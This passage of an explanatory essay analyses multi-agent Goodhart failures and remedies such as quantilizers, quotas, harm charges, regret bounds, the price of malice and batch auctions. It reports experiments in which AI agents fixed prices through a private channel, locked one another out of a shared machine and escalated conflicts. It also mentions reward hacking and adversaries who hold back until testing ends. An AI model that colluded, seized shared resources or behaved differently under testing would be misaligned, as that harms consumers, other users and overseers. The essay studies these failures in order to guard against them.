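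That guarantee covers one party's choice, but not the combined effect of several. Suppose all three blind parties become quantilizers, and each picks with equal probability from its highest few numbers:

| Each party picks from | Chance of collapse | Average earnings per party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 only | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 88% | 1.75 |
| 2 to 4 | 37% | 2.26 |
| 1 to 4 | 16% | 2.19 |
| 0 to 4 | 8% | 1.84 |

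Slight softening makes things worse, because parties that pick from 3 and 4 take less and still usually cause a collapse. Picking from 2 to 4 works best, but a party can't work that out without knowing the threshold. Parties that know the threshold can agree on 3 instead.

Quantilizers also do badly when another party keeps maximizing. If two parties pick from 2 to 4 and the third always picks 4, the third averages about 2.7 and the other two about 1.7, less than they got when everyone maximized.

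*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this remedy as unlikely to be worthwhile even for a single AI system, because it restricts all of the system's planning, not just the harmful part. The paper gives more support to training agents over short time horizons, which can stop them from learning multi-step reward hacks. But an agent with a short horizon also has less reason to conserve resources, such as fish stocks, for later years.

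Manheim argues that softer optimization can keep an agent from exploiting others or overoptimizing by accident, but doesn't protect it from exploiters or from systemic failures that arise when agents interact. The earlier example of a victim choosing among ten noisy readings supports this. If the victim picks at random from its top three readings instead of taking the highest, its average result falls from 1.1 to about 0.8 in the less noisy pool and from 0.5 to about 0.3 in the noisier one. The opponent does less damage, but the victim is worse off in both pools.

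### Hiding the metric

For adversarial cases, *Goodhart Taxonomy* offers nearly the opposite advice. Garrabrant suggests keeping the metric secret, for instance by not telling employees how the company evaluates them, but thinks this is unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary. He also suggests choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that adversaries have little control over which option wins.

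Suppose you want to go to Mars and use a complicated process to search for a plan. An adversary within that process might suggest building a superintelligence that gets you there and also kills you. If you select only for speed, a plan without the superintelligence might win because it takes less time. Garrabrant stresses that selecting only for speed isn't a good plan, since the fastest route might involve acceleration that no human could survive. It is also the wrong response to an accident, because someone who has overoptimized a metric by mistake should optimize it less.

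Secrecy can work against a weak adversary. In the earlier classroom example, the teacher could announce that either the test or the homework will count, without saying which. If the student thinks both are equally likely, studying is the best choice on average, just as it was when each counted for half. But a student who finds out that only the test counts will cheat.

Hiding information doesn't help when the parties caused a collapse because they could already see too little. A trial period without visible problems also isn't good evidence that secrecy works. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversarial failures are hard to observe at low levels of optimization, partly because adversaries won't want to start manipulating until testing is over.

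### Sharing information and opening a channel

Hammond and colleagues list communication and shared conventions as directions for reducing miscoordination, and trust, incentives and the governance of agents as directions for reducing conflict. Talk alone is sometimes enough. In the three-party example, a promise to pick 3 is believable because a party that expects the others to keep the promise does best by keeping it too. In Ana and Ben's dilemma, each does better by padding, whatever the other promises, so a promise needs a penalty for breaking it. The party with the side payment would also promise to pick 3, so its promise is not evidence that it will.

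Anthropic's agents stopped escalating once they recognized that the others had conflicting instructions, so an easy remedy to try is telling agents about such conflicts at the start. For agents like those that flooded the job queue, Anthropic suggests a central forum where they can agree on protocols, but says that whether this works would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on the model. A forum that humans can read seems safer than the private channel that agents used to fix prices. It might not prevent price fixing, though, because the same agents also matched prices through a public board.

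A channel is also of limited use if agents can't tell whom to believe. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the other reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

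Agents may also fail to use true information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. An agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%.

### Quotas and charges

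People who share a fishery or a pasture often agree on how much each may take. Citing Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage such resources, Manheim writes that to coordinate, users must first anticipate or notice the conflict, and must also have a reliable mechanism for dealing with it. The blind parties don't meet the first condition. The informed parties stuck at 4 do, but they lack a mechanism.

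A quota is itself a metric, so people may game it. If inspectors count only the fish a crew lands, the crew can throw less valuable fish back dead and fill its quota with the rest. The recorded catch then stays within the limit while the stock keeps falling. Manheim warns that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms, but adds that algorithmic game theory offers some ways to build mechanisms that prevent this.

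A regulator can charge parties for the harm they do to others instead of setting a cap. The result depends on how the regulator measures the harm. When all three parties pick 4, no single party's last unit causes the collapse. A regulator who charges each party only for the harm done by its last unit will therefore charge nothing, and all three will stay at 4.

Suppose the regulator instead asks what would have happened if a party had taken nothing. The other two take 8 together, so the resource would have survived and each of them would have kept 2 more. The party therefore owes 4, their combined loss. This charge would leave it with −2, so it does better by taking only 1 and preventing the collapse. Under this charge, ordinary parties have no equilibrium in which the resource collapses.

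The same charge barely deters the party with the side payment. If it causes a collapse while the others hold at 3, it gets 7 and pays 4, which leaves it with 3, the same as it would get by holding back. A side payment of 6 instead of 5 would make the collapse profitable. Charges suit rivals whose gains the regulator can estimate, but they are much less reliable against a party with a large hidden gain.

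### What it costs to assume the worst

A party can avoid much of the diagnosis by designing for the worst case, which means choosing a strategy that does acceptably whatever the others do. Research on learning in games gives one measure of how much performance a party loses by being this cautious.

Suppose a learner chooses one of *n* actions in each of *T* rounds. After each round, it sees the loss each action would have caused, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight.

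Hedge, a standard method, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−η × that action's total past loss). The learning rate, η, controls how quickly the learner moves towards actions that have done well. With a suitable rate, the regret over T rounds with n actions grows no faster than √(T log n) for any sequence of losses. No method can achieve slower growth against an adversary who knows the method and chooses the losses.

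Other learners are more predictable than an adversary. If they adjust gradually, the next round's losses will resemble the last round's. A variant of Hedge called Optimistic Hedge uses this by counting the most recent losses twice, the second time as a forecast. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) proves that if all players use Optimistic Hedge with a suitable learning rate, each player's regret over T rounds grows no faster than log⁴T. The forecast is essential, because ordinary Hedge can have regret of order √T even against one other Hedge learner in a game where each player has two actions.

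Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, give a simpler proof of a more recent bound that grows only like log T. Ignoring constants and the size of the game, and using base-2 logarithms, the three growth rates compare like this:

| Rounds (T) | Any adversary: √T | All learners, 2021 bound: log⁴T | All learners, later bound: log T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 158,000 | 20 |
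| 1 trillion | 1 million | 2.5 million | 40 |
| 1 quintillion | 1 billion | 12.8 million | 60 |

The 2021 bound falls below √T only after about 13 trillion rounds, so it matters more for the theory than for any party deciding how cautious to be. The constants that the table ignores can also be large. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) presents a method that keeps each player's regret below a fixed limit forever if everyone uses it. For three players with ten actions each, and payoffs between −1 and 1, that limit is about 88,000, which √T takes nearly 8 billion rounds to reach. Actual regret may be far below any of these limits.

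Harmless opponents don't guarantee low regret either. Dagan and colleagues proved that two players using Optimistic Hedge can keep their regret constant, but that in some games with three players and many actions, one player's regret grows in proportion to T unless the learning rate is extremely low. That is worse than ordinary Hedge's guarantee against an adversary. In these games, two players fall into a cycle that repeats every four rounds, and the third gets out of step with them because it keeps forecasting that the next round will resemble the last.

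A learner doesn't have to decide in advance whether to trust the others. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that Optimistic Hedge with an adaptive learning rate can have low regret when the other learners use it too, and still keep roughly the usual guarantee against an adversary. Abbadi and colleagues note that a switching rule would make their method robust too. If a player's regret exceeds the limit that holds when everyone uses the method, someone must have departed from it, and the player can switch to a method designed for adversaries without knowing whether the cause was a bug or an attack.

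These results require parties to see what every alternative would have earned, which real parties rarely can. Regret also measures only how much more a party could have earned by choosing differently, given what the others did. When the three informed parties all pick 4, none of them has any regret, so low regret doesn't rule out a joint proxy failure.

### The price of malice

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) measures the difference between selfish and malicious participants. Computer scientists already measured the harm done by selfishness with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the participants could achieve together. The paper adds the price of malice, which is the factor by which the worst equilibrium gets worse when some participants want to make the others' costs as high as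 possible.

In the three-party example, an ordinary party earns 3 in the best symmetric outcome, 2 in the worst equilibrium among selfish parties, and 1 when a hidden saboteur causes the collapse. Selfishness can therefore reduce a party's earnings by a third, and hidden malice can halve what remains. If the other two parties know about the side payment, they earn at least 2 on average in any equilibrium, so the extra loss comes from not knowing about it.

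Moscibroda and colleagues used a game about computer viruses. The owner of each of *n* computers in a grid can install antivirus software at a cost of 1. An infection costs L. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads to all the unprotected computers connected to it. Each computer in a connected group of *k* unprotected computers has an expected loss of L × k/n, so its owner is indifferent about installing the software when k = n/L. With 10,000 computers and L = 100, groups of about 100 can stay unprotected.

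A malicious owner claims to have installed the software but hasn't. If this owner's computer is between two groups of 100, it joins them into a group of 201. Every member's expected loss rises from 1 to about 2, but the members still believe it is 1. According to *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy* (Dabrowski, 2006), if *b* owners are lying, *s* are merely selfish and nobody suspects anything, the price of malice grows like 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL). If we ignore constant factors, 10 liars would double the cost in this grid, and 40 would multiply it by 17.

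The result can reverse if the selfish owners know how many liars there are and try to minimize their worst possible cost. More of them then install the software, and the price of malice can fall below 1, meaning the selfish owners do better with liars than without them. Schmid (2007), in *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*, calls this the "fear factor". Dabrowski objects that the original analysis uses different equilibria for informed and uninformed owners without much justification.

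Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, found that possible malice can also reduce delays when players share resources that slow down as more people use them. But it can make such a system less stable. When every player is selfish, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, but Gairing showed that there may be none when players might be malicious.

Schmid recommends using incentives or taxes when the price of anarchy is high, and protecting the system, for instance by requiring a login, when the price of malice is high. Schmid also suggests adding malicious agents to systems where the threat they pose makes selfish agents cooperate.

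Whether that last suggestion works depends on what frightened participants can do. In the virus game, the only way to protect yourself also protects your neighbours. But the agents in Anthropic's backend experiment could protect their work by locking the others out, so their belief in an enemy left everyone worse off.

### A remedy that needs little diagnosis

Changing a system's rules can help regardless of what its participants intended. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes such a change for financial exchanges, most of which process orders one at a time as they arrive. When public news changes the value of a share, a firm that has posted a price rushes to cancel it, while other firms rush to trade at the old price. If N equally fast firms race with the same news and technology, the firm that posted the price loses with probability (N − 1)/N (Budish,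 2023, *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*). With ten firms, it loses 90% of the time.

A tiny speed advantage is therefore worth a great deal. In 2010, Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable from New York to Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made it obsolete. Budish estimates that the race costs around $10 billion a year. Investors pay for it, because firms that post prices widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover what they lose to faster rivals.

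In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them at a single price. A firm that is one millisecond faster than its rivals benefits only if news arrives at the very end of that period, which happens about 1% of the time. Otherwise its rivals also have time to react, and firms that want to trade at the old price have to outbid one another.

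An exchange can adopt this rule without finding out whether any firm anticipated or exploited another. The rule removes most of the reward for speed, so firms have much less reason to spend money on being faster. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argued that markets with batch auctions would have more orders waiting and so be less vulnerable to small flash crashes.

Batching wouldn't fix every market problem. The program that sold E-minis in May 2010 without regard to price could have done the same in a series of auctions. The exchange still has to identify the rule that makes a contest wasteful, even if it can ignore the contestants' motives.

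### Two ways to be wrong

Even remedies that work in every case cost something, so the chance of an attack affects how much to spend on them. Suppose a regulator expects three informed parties to hold back and earn 3 each, unless one of them is a hidden saboteur, in which case the other two earn 1 each. If the chance of a saboteur is *s*, an ordinary party expects to earn 3 − 2*s* without a cap. With an enforced cap, it earns 3 minus its share of the enforcement cost. The cap is worthwhile if that share is less than 2*s*, which is 0.2 when the chance of a saboteur is 10%.

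But groups without a saboteur may also fail. If one in five of them ends up at 4 each, which is roughly the failure rate in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment with a known threshold, the cap is worth up to 0.38 per party. It would be worth 0.2 even if saboteurs didn't exist. So a regulator who can't tell accidents from attacks can still have a good reason to impose a cap.

Mistaking an accident for an attack can start a real conflict, as it seems to have done among Anthropic's agents. In the three-party example, a party that wrongly expects another to take 4 may take 4 itself. If the others still take 3, the suspicious party earns 2 and the others earn 1 each, so the group's total earnings fall from 9 to 4. The others then have good reason to suspect sabotage.

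Someone who mistakes an attack for an accident leaves the attacker free to learn and try again. Manheim expects others to exploit many AI systems that are currently successful but naive, and doubts that anyone could protect them after deployment without a recall. That seems too pessimistic where someone controls the rules. For example, the cancelled exports stopped after CAISO banned them, although it had already paid for some.

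Anthropic points out that making its agents more sceptical would protect them from a lying scout, but would also make them less likely to believe the one colleague who holds the decisive fact. People deal with this trade-off partly through institutions such as reputation and courts, which penalize lying without requiring anyone to distrust everybody. Anthropic thinks AI agents don't yet have an equivalent.

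When the diagnosis is uncertain, it makes sense to start with remedies that do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. Limiting each agent's control over a shared machine prevents lockouts whether the agents are hostile or just confused. Retaliation helps only if there is an attacker, and it may turn a confused agent into one.

| Diagnosis | First remedy | Sign that it is failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
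| The parties didn't know about one another or the threshold | Publish the threshold and the running total, and give the parties a way to talk | The total stays above the threshold after everyone has seen it |
| The parties know the danger but can't trust one another to hold back | A binding agreement, an enforced cap or a charge for harm | Reported use falls, but the resource keeps declining |
| The parties waste money competing for an advantage | Change the rule that rewards the spending | They spend as much on some other advantage |
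| One party exploits another's metric | Replace the metric or check it against the goal | The new metric improves, but the goal doesn't |
| One party gains from the failure itself | Disclose outside interests, limit access and set penalties above the possible gain | Breaches continue and cluster when they do the most damage |
| The parties cooperate at outsiders' expense | Stop private communication and the sharing of confidential data | Prices stay high and still move together |
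| The diagnosis is unclear | Limit the damage any party can do, and keep records | Parties find ways around the limits, or the limits block harmless work |
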